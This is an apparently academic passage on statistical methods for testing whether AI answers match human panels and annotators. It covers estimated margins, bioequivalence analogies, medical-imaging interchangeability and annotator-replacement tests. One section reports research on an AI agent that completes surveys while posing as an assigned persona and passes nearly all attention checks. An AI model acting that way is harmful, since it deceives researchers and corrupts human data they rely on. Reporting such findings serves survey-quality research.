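Researchers who compare AI with people across many items often report a correlation alongside a human ceiling, the correlation that two groups of people would reach with each other. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, asked 21 language models what came to mind for abstract words, sorted the answers into categories such as emotion and social life, and correlated the category frequencies with those in human answers. The best model reached 0.37 in one experiment, where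 the human ceiling was 0.97, and 0.33 in another, where the ceiling was 0.91. On a task of rating words on given dimensions, the best model reached 0.76, and the ceiling was 0.89.

These ceilings show how well two random groups from the same pool of people would agree. Two separately recruited panels would probably agree less, so the ceilings may be too high a standard for a new panel. This difference could hardly explain a gap between 0.37 and 0.97, but it might explain part of the gap between 0.76 and 0.89.

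Some studies instead use each person's own consistency as the ceiling. Hullman and colleagues describe one in which simulations of individuals reproduced those people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their own answers, for example, a simulation would need to match 68% to score 85%. This fairly allows for inconsistent respondents, but it doesn't measure differences between panels.

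### Why panels disagree

Some differences between panels reflect real differences between the people in them. In the AI survey, 64% of the Prolific sample had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the Ipsos sample. Yet the characteristics that Pauketat and colleagues measured, including exposure to AI, explained little of the gaps in attitudes. They accounted for only about 4% of the gap in moral concern about AI, and they predicted a gap in the opposite direction for beliefs about AI minds. Prompting a model with the demographic details of a panel's members may therefore not reproduce what is distinctive about that panel.

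Careless or dishonest answers are another cause. Mercer and Lau found that 8% of people in the opt-in samples answered "yes" to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions, compared with 1% in the probability-based panels. Answering "yes" regardless of the question inflates estimates of rare experiences the most. If 8% of a sample says "yes" to everything, a true rate of 0.4% becomes about 8%, and a true rate of 50% becomes 54%. In 2020, 0.4% of adults received workers' compensation, and the opt-in samples overestimated the figure by 9 points on average.

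A model that gave the correct figure would fail an equivalence test against such a sample. Weighting may not fix this, because people who answer carelessly may also misreport their age or ethnicity. Mercer and Lau found that respondents who claimed to be under 30 or Hispanic were the most likely to answer "yes" to many questions, and they suspect that many of those claims were false.

In *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples*, Stagnaro and colleagues studied 13,053 people from nine sources. The sources differed substantially in how attentive and honest their respondents were, how often they took surveys and how well they represented the population. Samples with demographic quotas were more representative but often less attentive. Removing careless respondents can change who remains in a sample, but in this study two attention checks early in the survey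 improved the quality of answers without making the samples less representative.

Frequent survey-takers are a separate problem from careless ones, because even those who read closely may recognise an experiment they have seen before, which could change its effect. This is one reason experience matters in the study by Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues.

Translation can add a difference unrelated to whether the respondent is human. In one of the two word experiments in *The Grounding Gap*, the models received English words, while the people had received the German originals. The other experiment found a similarly wide gap, and the paper mentions no translation for it, so translation probably isn't the main explanation for the gap in the first.

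Timing seems to matter less over a few months, at least for stable opinions. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the consistency of online opt-in polls* (2021) describes three identical surveys of about 2,000 people each, bought from one vendor in April, May and June 2018. Of 285 answer categories, 267 differed by 3 points or less from month to month, roughly what sampling error would produce. The surveys avoided topics on which opinion was likely to shift, and three months of data from one vendor can't show how much results change over several years.

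Researchers disagree about which type of panel makes the best baseline. Enns and Marshall (2026), who work for a company that sells both probability-based and opt-in samples, argue in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that random recruitment no longer signals accuracy. Their concern about participation has some basis, since the cumulative response rates in Mercer and Lau's probability-based panels were only 1.4% to 7%, and all three panels overestimated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points. But the same panels had less than half the average error of the opt-in samples, so random recruitment still seemed to indicate greater accuracy in 2021.

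### Answers written by language models

A human panel is a poor baseline if language models wrote some of its answers. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025), about a third of the Prolific participants surveyed said they had used a language model to help with open-ended survey questions. The share of all answers that come from AI could be lower, because people may use it only occasionally and have less reason to use it for multiple-choice questions.

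In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that completes whole surveys while keeping to an assigned persona. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, so checks designed for careless people cannot be relied on to catch a capable agent. This result doesn't show how many such agents are taking surveys.

If the model under test wrote some of the human panel's answers, it will look more human-like than it is. Suppose the true human average is 54, the model's is 60, and the model wrote 20% of the panel's answers. The panel's average becomes 55.2, which reduces the measured gap from 6 points to 4.8. With enough data, the model would pass an equivalence test with a 5-point margin, even though the true gap is larger than that.

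Answers from a different model can move the human baseline in either direction. On the Pew question where Opus was 1 point too high, GPT put dissatisfaction at 100%. If GPT had written a tenth of the answers counted as human, the human figure would have risen from 69% to about 72%, and Opus would have seemed 2 points too low.

Contamination also changes the differences between panels. If one model wrote 20% of the answers in every panel, a τ of 3.5 points would shrink to 2.8. If some panels contained many AI answers and others contained none, τ could grow. The older Pew studies and *Many Labs 2* avoid this problem because their data predate the wide availability of chatbots, but their figures may not describe today's panels. A researcher who needs a new baseline could recruit at least one panel in person, where it is harder for participants to have AI answer for them.

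### Typical spreads

The figures below come from different kinds of samples and measure spread in different ways, so they are not directly comparable.

| Target quantity | Human samples | Spread | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages, one vendor over three months | 3 of about 2,000 | 3 points or less for 94% of answers | Pew Research Center |
| Percentages, one type of recruitment | 3 probability-based and 3 opt-in, about 5,000 each | Median range of about 3 points (probability-based) or 4 (opt-in) | Calculated from Mercer and Lau |
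| Percentages, both types of recruitment | The same 6 | Median range of about 9 points; median standard deviation of about 3.5 | Calculated from Mercer and Lau |
| Percentages, including opinions and knowledge | 9 opt-in and 1 probability-based | Ranges from 4.4 to 26 points | Kennedy and colleagues |
| Attitudes to AI | 1 Ipsos and 1 Prolific | 9 points on a ban; 5 points on a 0 to 100 scale | Pauketat and colleagues |
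| Treatment effects | About 60 per experiment | τ above 0.20 for 1 of 28 effects, around 0.10 for 8 | *Many Labs 2* |
| Correlations across words | Groups from the same pool of people | 0.89 to 0.97 | Chlapanis and colleagues |

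## Deriving the margin from differences between human panels

The measured spreads suggest setting the margin so that the AI may differ from people by no more than human panels differ from each other. But researchers have to estimate those differences, usually from only a few panels, and the resulting uncertainty in the margin causes problems that don't arise with a fixed margin.

### Estimating tau from six panels

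The random-effects model, which appeared earlier in its Bayesian form, splits each panel's observed mean into three parts:

yᵢ = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ

As before, μ is the overall human mean, and τ is the standard deviation of the panels' true distances from it, uᵢ. The sampling error, eᵢ, is independent of uᵢ, so their variances add:

variance of the observed means = τ² + sampling variance

In the invented data set, the squared distances of the six panel means from their average of 55 add up to 70. Dividing by 5, one less than the number of panels, gives a variance of 14. Each mean has a sampling variance of 25²/400, or 1.56. Subtracting this leaves 12.4 for τ², so τ is about 3.5 points.

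The subtraction matters most when panels are small. With 40 people in each panel, the sampling variance would be 15.6, and the observed means would typically have a variance of about 28. Without the subtraction, a researcher would get a standard deviation of 5.3 instead of 3.5, and the margin would be wider only because the human panels were small.

When panels barely differ, the subtraction can produce a negative number, and researchers then set τ to zero. If the true τ were 1 point, this would happen in about three in ten studies with six panels of 400. No model can pass with a margin of zero, so the rule needs a minimum margin for questions where panels nearly agree.

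The estimate also depends on which panels are included. In Mercer and Lau's data, a margin derived from all six samples would be much wider than one derived from the three probability-based samples alone. Both are valid, but "as close as human panels are to each other" means something different in each case, so a researcher should say which panels the margin is based on.

### Distance from the average panel and distance between two panels

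If the panels' true means are normally distributed, 95% of them lie within 1.96τ (6.9 points in the example) of their average. This distance is a margin for comparing the model with the average of several panels.

Comparing the model with a single panel needs a wider margin, because that panel may be unusual. The difference between two randomly chosen panels has a variance of 2τ², so 95% of pairs differ by less than 1.96 × √2 × τ, or 9.8 points. This margin is too wide for a comparison with the average panel, because a model 9.8 points from the average would be further from it than 99% of human panels.

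Even with the right margin, the result of a comparison with a single panel depends on which panel the researcher has. With a margin of 9.8 points, the model's mean of 57 passes the equivalence test against five of the six panels. It fails against the panel that averaged 50, because the gap is 7 points and the 90% interval extends to 9.9, just past the margin.

Both margins are lenient, since a model can pass while being as unusual as the most unusual 5% of panels or pairs. Researchers can tighten them by multiplying by a fraction, such as the 0.5 or 0.8 that He and colleagues suggest for the margin they derive from two groups of annotators. For the average panel in the example, these fractions would give margins of 3.5 and 5.5 points.

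A stricter margin is easier to defend if it has a clear interpretation, as τ does. Two randomly chosen human panels have an average squared distance of 2τ². If the model is D points from the average panel, its average squared distance from a randomly chosen panel is D² + τ². This is less than 2τ² whenever D is less than τ, so by this measure a model within 3.5 points of the average is closer to a typical human panel than a second human panel would be.

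### Testing the model with an estimated margin

The model is 2 points above the pooled mean of 55. By the same formula as in the Bayesian version, the standard error of this gap is

√(1.25² + 14/6) ≈ 1.97

The 90% interval for the model's distance from the average panel therefore runs from −1.2 to 5.2 points. It lies inside the ±6.9 margin, so the model passes. Using the t distribution would widen the interval slightly, but the model would still pass.

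Six panels give only a rough estimate of τ. To get a 95% interval, we divide 70 by 12.8 and by 0.83, the 97.5th and 2.5th percentiles of a chi-squared distribution with five degrees of freedom, then subtract 1.56 from each result and take square roots. The interval runs from 2.0 to 9.1 points, so the margin of 1.96τ could be anywhere from 3.9 to 17.8. The model fails with a margin of 3.9, but with a margin of 17.8 even a model averaging 69 would pass, although no human panel averaged more than 60.

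If a researcher treats the estimated margin as the true one, the test no longer limits false positives to 5%. Suppose τ is 3.5 and the model's true distance from the average panel is 6.9 points, so it should fail. In repeated studies with six new panels each time, the model would pass about 9% of the time, because some sets of panels differ from each other more than usual, which widens the estimated margin. Larger panels don't solve this, because the uncertainty in τ comes mainly from having only six panels. Even with unlimited people in each panel and unlimited model answers, the rate would be about 10%.

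A margin based on one pair of panels is even less reliable. In the invented data, the gap ranges from 2 to 10 points across the 15 possible pairs. He et al. had this problem with political fact-checks, where their margin averaged 0.034 over ten runs with a standard deviation of 0.030.

### Making the margin more reliable

A cautious researcher can replace the estimate of τ with the lower end of its confidence interval. The one-sided 95% lower limit is 2.2 points, which gives a margin of 4.3, and the model fails because its interval reaches 5.2. This test is very strict because it assumes that τ is near the bottom of its plausible range and the model's distance is near the top. But it encourages researchers to collect more panels, which usually raises the lower limit and makes it easier for a human-like model to pass.

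**More panels.** The next table shows how the uncertainty would shrink if the variance of the observed means stayed at 14.

| Human panels | 95% interval for τ | Resulting margin (1.96τ) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 to 23.5 | 2.9 to 46 |
| 6 | 2.0 to 9.1 | 3.9 to 17.8 |
| 12 | 2.3 to 6.2 | 4.6 to 12.2 |
| 20 | 2.6 to 5.3 | 5.0 to 10.4 |
| 50 | 2.9 to 4.5 | 5.6 to 8.8 |

With about a dozen panels, a model 2 points from the average would pass even at the margin based on the lower limit. But few research teams can afford that many panels, and many would struggle to find a dozen separate sources.

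Researchers can estimate τ from earlier studies in which several panels answered similar questions. They can then fix the margin before the model answers anything, as an ordinary equivalence test requires. If 20 earlier questions had each gone to six panels, and all had the same τ, the 95% interval for τ could be as narrow as 3.0 to 4.2. In practice it would be wider, because a panel that is unusual on one question is often unusual on related ones. The assumption of a common τ is also doubtful, because the spread between Mercer and Lau's samples varied widely by question. The earlier questions therefore need to resemble the new one closely.

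A researcher can set the margin to 1.96τ or the largest error acceptable for the intended use, whichever is smaller. If that error is 5 points, the model in the example narrowly fails, since its interval ends at 5.2. Capping the margin this way also limits how much it can grow when a few unusual panels push the estimate of τ too high.

Koobs and Koning, in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, defend the alternative mentioned earlier of reporting a bound on the difference and leaving the margin to readers. Ng objected that an identical repeat of the study would meet the reported bound only half the time. Koobs and Koning reply that a bound is still more useful than a verdict. If a larger difference always means a larger loss for a decision-maker, the bound on the difference also limits the loss, with the same level of confidence.

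*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports bounds of this type and says they rule out larger effects but do not establish equivalence. In one replication the bound was 0.427 standard deviations, and the paper recommends reading that result as inconclusive. A model can fail a margin based on human panels but not a bound of this type. In the example, a researcher could report both by stating that the model is at most 5.2 points from the average panel, about 1.5 times the estimated τ.

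### Why falling inside the prediction interval is not enough

A prediction interval gives the range in which the value of a new human panel is expected to fall. For the six panels it is

55 ± 2.78 × √(12.4 + 14/6)

or about 44 to 66. The 2.78 comes from a t distribution with four degrees of freedom, a common choice when there are six panels. The model's mean of 57 is well inside this range, so a researcher might say that the model looks like just another human panel.

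This repeats the error of treating a nonsignificant difference as evidence of sameness. The null hypothesis is that the model behaves like a randomly chosen panel, and a mean inside the interval only fails to reject it. As with other tests of this kind, a model passes more easily when there is less data. With only the panels that averaged 52, 56 and 60, the same formula gives an interval from just below 0 to about 112, which covers the entire scale, so no model could fail. A less cautious choice of t distribution would give 37 to 75, which is still far wider than the spread of the panels. With 20 panels and the original variance, the interval would shrink to between 47 and 63, so a model averaging 64 would fail, although it would pass in a study with six panels.

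With unlimited panels, the prediction interval would narrow to 1.96τ on either side of the average, which is the range the equivalence margin allows. Uncertainty widens the range of observed means that pass under a prediction interval but narrows it under an equivalence test. With six panels, a model passes under the prediction interval if its observed mean is between 44 and 66, but passes an equivalence test with a margin of 6.9 only if its observed mean is between about 51.3 and 58.7. A model with a true mean of 62 would be just outside the margin, yet its observed mean would almost always fall inside the prediction interval.

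Prediction intervals are more informative when a model falls outside them than when it falls inside. Falling outside is evidence that the model differs from the kind of panels in the study, and this evidence is particularly convincing if there were few panels and the interval was wide.

### How drug regulators scaled their limits

Drug regulators have long used margins that depend on how much the reference product varies. The usual limits of 80% to 125% apply only to the average amounts of a drug that reach the blood. FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2001) added two methods that compare the distance between the new product and the reference with the distance between two doses of the reference. The new product is acceptable if the first distance is not much greater than the second.

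**Population bioequivalence** imagines giving the two doses to different people. It uses the criterion

[(μT − μR)² + σT² − σR²] / σR² ≤ θ

where T is the test product, R is the reference, μ is an average on a logarithmic scale, σ is the total standard deviation, and θ is the limit.

**Individual bioequivalence** is defined as if the same person took both doses. It uses within-person variances instead of total variances, and adds a term for how much the difference between the products varies from person to person. Two products can have the same average but still affect some people differently. The guidance estimates that if the averages are identical and these individual differences have a standard deviation of 0.1356, about 10% of people would have an average ratio outside 80% to 125%.

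FDA's standard for individual bioequivalence was based on a maximum ratio of 1.25 between the two distances (each measured as the square root of an average squared distance). The same limit for panels would allow the model to be up to 1.46τ, or 5.1 points, from the average panel. The model in the example would narrowly fail.

When a criterion combines averages and variances, a test product that varies less than the reference makes σT² − σR² negative, which offsets some of the difference in averages. Language models often vary less than people, so this fault could help them pass such a criterion. The guidance limited the problem for drugs by also requiring the observed ratio of the averages to lie between 80% and 125%.

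Scaling would make the limits needlessly narrow for references that hardly vary, so below a certain level of variation the guidance's criterion divides by a constant instead. A similar minimum would solve the problem of an estimated τ of zero. But with a switch between rules, a product could pass just below the changeover point and fail just above it. FDA allowed companies using individual bioequivalence to choose either rule, which raised the false positive rate to about 6.5% near that point.

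The FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2026) replaced the earlier guidance in May 2026. According to the notice announcing it, the new version covers population bioequivalence, as well as scaled limits for highly variable drugs and for drugs with a narrow therapeutic index, whose effective and harmful doses are close together.

### Highly variable drugs

The amount of a highly variable drug that reaches the blood can differ considerably between doses in the same person. Trials of such drugs may need 100 or more people to meet the usual limits. *Bioequivalence* quotes a warning that under typical conditions such a product "may not be found bioequivalent to itself".

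*Pharmacokinetics and safety of highly variable valsartan in single-pill combination with amlodipine* reports a trial that used FDA's solution. If the reference product's standard deviation within a person is at least 0.294 on the logarithmic scale, the company can test whether

(μT − μR)² − θσ² ≤ 0, with θ = (ln 1.25 / 0.25)²

Here σ is that within-person standard deviation. The product passes if the 95% upper confidence limit for the left-hand side is at or below zero and the observed ratio of averages is between 80% and 125%. The scaled limits can be wide, at about 77% to 130% for a standard deviation of 0.294 and 64% to 156% for one of 0.5. The cap on the observed ratio is therefore important, although it does not account for the uncertainty of that ratio.

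This rule tests the difference and the variation together, so the uncertainty of both affects the result, whereas estimating a margin first and treating it as known would ignore the margin's uncertainty. *The bioequivalence study design recommendations for immediate-release solid oral dosage forms* notes this advantage in a comparison of regulators. Most other regulators widen the acceptance limits as the reference varies more, up to a maximum. That approach is easier to explain, but its limits depend on chance.

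We can apply the joint test to the panels by asking whether D² − 1.96²τ² is below zero. The estimate is 4 − 47.8, or −43.8. At the upper end of its 90% interval, the model's distance squared is 27.5, which is 23.5 more than the estimate. At the lower limit for τ, the second term is 18.3, which is 29.5 less than the estimate. Howe's approximation, which the valsartan trial used, combines these two allowances:

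−43.8 + √(23.5² + 29.5²) ≈ −6

The result is below zero, so the model passes. In the earlier scenario where an estimated margin led to a false positive rate of 9%, the joint test keeps the rate below 5%. The joint test is less strict than using the lower limit for τ because it doesn't assume that both estimates are badly off at once. For a study with only a few panels, it is probably the best of these methods, as long as the panels are a fair sample of the sources the researcher has in mind.

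Scaled limits can still produce more false positives near the level of variation at which they begin to change. *Evaluation of a Proposed Approach for the Determination of the Bioequivalence Acceptance* found this problem in a European proposal for drugs with a narrow therapeutic index. Requiring the observed ratio to lie between 90% and 111% reduced the risk of approving products that differed too much.

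### The biosimilar proposal

Biosimilars are near-copies of biological drugs, which are made in living cells. Batches of the original drug, called lots, differ from one another much as human panels do. *Analytical Similarity Assessment in Biosimilar Studies* (Chow, Song and Bai, 2016) describes FDA's proposal for the properties most relevant to a drug's clinical effects. The biosimilar's manufacturer would measure one value from each lot of the original drug, calculate their standard deviation, and show that the two products' averages differed by less than 1.5 times that standard deviation. In the invented data, 1.5τ is 5.3 points, almost exactly where the model's 90% interval ends.

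Chow and colleagues objected that the proposal treated an estimated standard deviation as the true one. A company that happened to test unusually consistent reference lots would face a narrow margin and might fail through bad luck. Even the original drug could fail against itself if the margin were set using consistent lots and then applied to more variable lots from the same manufacturer.

An estimated margin can also be too wide. *Statistical Considerations in Demonstrating CMC Analytical Similarity for a Biosimilar Product* shows that the recommended test's false positive rate exceeded its stated level and that larger samples could not correct this. Testing more lots makes the margin more accurate, but it also reduces the standard error of the difference between the products, which makes the test more sensitive to any remaining error in the margin. The paper recommends testing the difference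 divided by the standard deviation, which keeps the false positive rate at the intended level.

Chow suggested replacing the estimated standard deviation with its upper confidence limit. This protects companies from a margin that is too narrow by chance, but it makes false positives more likely. With six lots, it would more than double the margin, and fewer lots would widen it further. A researcher who used this method with human panels could therefore make the test easier to pass by collecting less data.

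FDA issued draft guidance on these comparisons in September 2017. According to RAPS's *FDA Offers Draft Guidance on Statistical Approaches*, the agency told companies to derive the acceptance criteria from data on the reference product. FDA withdrew the draft the following June, after comments about the number of reference lots and the statistical methods, among other issues (FDA, 2018). It said future guidance would consider appropriate ways to account for differences between lots. FDA thus left open the idea of basing a margin on the reference product's own variation, but the withdrawal shows how hard it is to turn that idea into a workable rule.

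### Noisy panels and impossible standards

The main objection to a margin based on τ is that poor human data can make any AI look human. Suppose attentive people average 54 in all six panels, but in three panels 15% of people click 100 without reading the question. Those three panels would average about 61, and the estimate of τ would be about 3.6 even though the average among attentive people is the same in every panel. A model averaging 60 would pass with a margin of 1.96τ, despite being 6 points above the attentive respondents. Subtracting sampling error doesn't help, because the panels really differ in their share of careless respondents.

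A single odd panel can have an even larger effect. If the researcher added a seventh panel with a mean of 75, the estimate of τ would rise from 3.5 to 8.2 and the margin from 6.9 to 16.1. A model averaging 65, higher than any of the original six panels, would then pass. Researchers could cause this without being dishonest, for example by including a cheap source with many careless respondents because it was available.

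Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing the panels and the rules for excluding careless respondents before they see the model's answers. A sensible rule is to include only panels they would trust as a study's only human sample. Omar and colleagues use a margin for labelling that widens when people disagree more, and for a similar reason they recommend their test only where agreement among people is at least 0.2.

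The reply to the objection is that a fixed margin can demand more of an AI than people achieve. If τ is 3.5, about 16% of human sources truly differ from the average panel by more than 5 points. A new panel of 400 people tested in the model's place would pass only about a third of the time with a 5-point margin, and only about 64% of the time with a 6.9-point margin. A model that fails may therefore be no more unusual than a human panel, just as a highly variable drug may fail a comparison with itself.

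This is a good reason to use τ when the claim is that a model resembles another human panel, but not to accept larger errors when someone plans to rely on the model's answers. Regulators can widen the limits for highly variable drugs because most of these drugs are safe and effective over a wide range of doses. Disagreement between human panels doesn't show that larger errors are safe. If an agency needs an average that is accurate to within 5 points, a 7-point error is too large even when panels differ by 10.

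With the invented data, the model passes the joint test, so a researcher could reasonably say that it is about as close to the average panel as human panels are. But the researcher could not promise the agency an error below 5 points. The agency should be just as cautious about relying on any one of the six human panels.

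## Replacing one person in a group with an AI

When several people label the same documents or read the same medical scans, researchers can compare an AI with individual people as well as with their average. They can replace one person with the AI and check whether the group still agrees as much as before. Medical researchers use these tests because many scans have no known right answer, so they can only compare a new method with expert readers, who often disagree.

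### Interchangeability tests in medical imaging

Obuchowski and colleagues set out one such test in *Testing for interchangeability of imaging tests*. Their formula compares a new imaging test with an established one, but an AI can take the place of the new test. Suppose an AI and several radiologists measure the same angle on the same X-rays. The individual equivalence index is

γ = average of (AI − reader)² − average of (reader − another reader)²

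An index (γ) of zero means that the AI differs from a reader as much as two readers differ from each other. The null hypothesis is that γ is above a margin fixed in advance, and the AI passes if the upper confidence limit for γ is below that margin. Despite the name of the index, this is a non-inferiority test, because an AI that agrees with readers better than they agree with each other has a negative index and passes easily.

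Interchangeability requires more than equal performance across a population of patients. If an AI and a radiologist each found 90% of tumours but missed different ones, a hospital could expect either to miss the same number. But an individual patient's result would depend on which of them read the scan.

For categorical findings, researchers can subtract one agreement rate from another. If two radiologists agree on 85% of scans and an AI agrees with a radiologist on 82%, the index is 3 percentage points. *MRI of non-specific low back pain and/or lumbar radiculopathy* uses this method to compare two ways of scanning the spine, and resamples the patients 1,000 times to get a confidence interval.

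*Equivalence of Anteroposterior and Frog-Leg Lateral Radiographs in Measuring Acetabular Index*, which compares two X-ray views of children's hips, sets a margin of 3 degrees for the square root of γ, so γ itself must be below 9. An AI could meet this standard while being clearly biased. If the AI has a constant bias b, and its errors and the readers' errors are independent, with standard deviations σ(AI) and σ(R), then

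γ = b² + σ(AI)² − σ(R)²

This index has the same form as the numerator of the FDA's criterion for population bioequivalence. It also has the same weakness, because consistency offsets bias. Suppose the readers' errors have a standard deviation of 3 degrees. An AI that read every angle exactly 4 degrees too high would have an index of 16 − 9 = 7, so with enough data it would pass. Researchers should therefore report the AI's average error as well as the index.

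Barnhart and Haber drew on the FDA's guidelines for individual bioequivalence to assess whether measurement methods are interchangeable. A related measure, the individual equivalence coefficient, expresses how much the AI disagrees with people relative to how much people disagree with one another. *Artificial intelligence fully automated analysis of handheld echocardiography in real‐world patients* applies it to an AI that measures how well the heart pumps. The human measurements come from the hospital's usual report and from a core laboratory's separate reading of the scan.

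A rectal cancer study shows how the calculation works with an AI. *Artificial intelligence for evaluation of magnetic resonance imaging-detected extramural vascular invasion* tested a model that looks for cancer that has spread into veins outside the bowel wall. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which scores how well two raters agree after correcting for chance. Two people who annotated the scans had a kappa of 0.694 with each other, which can serve as the human benchmark. We calculated the last two columns below from the published kappas and standard errors.

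| Radiologist | Kappa with the AI | Benchmark minus this kappa | One-sided 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | 0.713 | −0.02 | 0.09 |
| Senior | 0.736 | −0.04 | 0.06 |
| Mid-level | 0.662 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Mid-level | 0.649 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

With a margin of 0.1, the AI would pass when compared with either senior radiologist, but the comparisons with the mid-level radiologists would be inconclusive. These confidence limits are calculated as if the kappas were independent. If the kappas come from the same patients, resampling the patients would give more accurate and probably narrower limits.

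The study's own significance test found no significant difference between the AI's agreement with senior radiologists and the agreement between senior and mid-level radiologists (z = 1.787, p = 0.074). With a z of that size, the 90% interval runs from just above zero to almost twice the observed gap, so the result can't show that the gap is small. If the positive z means that the AI agreed with the senior radiologists more than their mid-level colleagues did, then "no significant difference" understates how well the AI did.

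### A Turing test for annotators

He et al. adapted the idea of swapping one rater to text labelling and called their method a "Statistical Turing Test". They took 100 items from each of two existing data sets, MovieLens and PolitiFact. In MovieLens, people rate films from 1 to 5. In PolitiFact, crowd workers judge politicians' statements on a three-level scale of truthfulness. They then had GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now old, label the items. For the films, the prompt told the model to act as "an average movie watcher".

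The test has five steps:

1. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for a group of people. The formula is α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. If people disagree on 20% of pairs of labels and chance would produce 50%, alpha is 0.6.
2. Replace one person's labels with the model's, only on the items that person labelled, and recalculate alpha. Do this for each person in turn.
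3. Run a paired bootstrap. In each draw, calculate the human alpha and all the substituted alphas on the same 40 resampled items.
4. Calculate a margin from a second group of people who labelled the same items. The margin is the difference between the two human groups' alphas, multiplied by a fraction that the researcher chooses.
5. Use TOST to check whether the average alpha with the model is within the margin of the average human alpha.

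He and colleagues ran the whole procedure ten times with 300 bootstrap draws. As a control, they also replaced people with random labels. The p-values in the table are for whichever of the two one-sided tests was harder to pass.

| | Film ratings | Fact-checks |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 19 | 43 |
| Human alpha | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha with the model | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha with random labels | 0.164 | 0.090 |
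| Margin (average and standard deviation) | 0.025 ± 0.014 | 0.034 ± 0.030 |
| p-value for the model | 0.004 | 0.155 |
| p-value for random labels | 0.505 | 0.092 |

The model therefore passed on film ratings but failed on fact-checks. He and colleagues suggest that it had learned common opinions about films from its training text, whereas checking facts requires knowledge and evidence.

### Problems with the margin, the p-values and the size of the group

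The result for fact-checks looks odd because the model failed even though it changed alpha by only 0.002, far less than the average margin of 0.034. Random labels changed alpha more, by 0.008, but came closer to passing.

The likely cause is the margin, which is unreliable because it comes from a single pair of groups. It varied far more across the ten runs than the human alpha, whose standard deviation was 0.004. When the two groups happen to have similar alphas, hardly any substitute can pass. He and colleagues acknowledge that small margins and high variability can cause a failure. But they also say the model lowered reliability on the fact-checks, although on average it did not.

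A separate problem is that the p-values may depend on the number of bootstrap draws. The standard error in the TOST formula is s√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where s is the standard deviation of the bootstrapped alphas. The paper doesn't define n₁ and n₂, but the next sentence gives the sample sizes as B₁ and B₂, and B is the paper's symbol for the number of bootstrap draws. If the test does use the number of draws as its sample size, a researcher can lower the p-value by taking more draws.

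Suppose the bootstrapped alphas have a standard deviation of 0.02, the observed difference is zero and the margin is 0.005. The formula would give a p-value of about 0.11 with 50 draws, 0.04 with 100 and less than 0.001 with 500, even though no more items had been labelled. He and colleagues tried between 50 and 500 draws. On the film ratings, p tended to fall as the number of draws rose, which they took as a sign of increasing stability. They found no consistent pattern on the fact-checks. The usual bootstrap interval avoids this problem because more draws make it smoother but not narrower.

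He and colleagues also seem to make a mistake in calculating the minimum number of items. The formula takes a z-score, but they enter 0.95, which looks like the confidence level. This gives a minimum of 32 items per bootstrap sample, whereas a z-score of 1.645 would give 95 and 1.96 would give 135. They multiply this minimum by 2.5 to get the size of the full data set, so their minimum of 80 items should probably be 240 or more.

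The most serious problem is that replacing one person in a large group barely changes alpha. Each pair of labels involves two people, so replacing one of the 43 people in the fact-check test affects, on average, 2 in every 43 pairs, or about 5%. If the substitute agreed with people only by chance, alpha would fall by about 5%, from 0.098 to 0.093. The random labels in the experiment lowered it to 0.090, a drop of about a quarter of the average margin. The film test had 19 people and a higher alpha to begin with, so random labels had a larger effect and clearly failed. The method could therefore distinguish a random labeller from a person in the film test, but not reliably in the fact-check test.

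He and colleagues derive this relationship themselves, showing that the effect of a swap shrinks in proportion to the number of annotators. They chose groups of 19 for the films because the effect levels off at about that size. A larger group makes alpha more stable, but it also makes a bad substitute harder to detect. On the fact-checks, the model, unlike people, avoided strong labels such as "true" and "false" and stayed near the middle of the scale, yet the average alpha hardly changed.

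The margin is also based on the wrong comparison. The difference between two groups of 43 shows how much alpha varies when all 43 people are different, but the test replaces only one of them. A fairer margin would be based on how much alpha changes when one person is replaced with another.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

Comparing the AI with one person at a time avoids this dilution. *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* made this comparison for an AI that looks for prolonged seizures in recordings of brain activity. Experts often disagree about these recordings, so the study used the reviewers' majority decision as the benchmark.

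Scoring reviewers against a majority that includes their own votes gives them an unfair advantage over the AI. One reviewer identified 75% of the cases when their own vote counted towards the majority, but only 60% when it didn't, while the AI identified all the cases in the latter comparison. In six comparisons that excluded the reviewer's own vote, the AI identified at least as large a share of the cases as the reviewer, but in five of them it raised more false alarms. Each comparison had only three to eight cases, so one more missed case could change the result considerably.

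Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) turned this kind of comparison into a statistical test in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. The test needs at least three people to label the same items, and Calderon and colleagues recommend using 50 to 100. It leaves out one person at a time and checks, for each item, whether the model or that person agrees better with the others. A tie counts in favour of both.

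Suppose that on 100 texts the model agrees better with the rest of the group on 12, the person agrees better on 15, and they tie on 73. The model is then at least as good as the person on 85% of the texts, and the person is at least as good as the model on 88%. The null hypothesis is that the person's percentage exceeds the model's by at least a margin ε. The difference is 3 points, with a standard error of about 5.2. With a margin of 10 points, p is about 0.09, so the model does not count as beating this person. It does count as beating them with a margin of 20 points, because p is then below 0.001.

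The test repeats this for every person, with a correction for multiple testing, and the model passes if it beats at least half of them. The test needs the correction because the model doesn't have to beat everyone. If it did, the reasoning behind TOST would apply and the test wouldn't need a correction.

Calderon and colleagues set the margin at 10 points for crowd workers, 15 for skilled annotators and 20 for experts. They call it a cost-benefit penalty, because a cheap model can be worth using even if it is slightly worse than an expensive person. These margins make sense for a researcher with a limited budget, but they make the test most lenient where the human judgements are most expert, and an expert's high fee does not make the model's mistakes less harmful.

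In the main experiment, six models from 2024 and earlier labelled ten data sets. On two of these, which involved comparing chatbot conversations and rating summaries, no model passed. Results also varied within a data set. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on colour but did poorly on shape.

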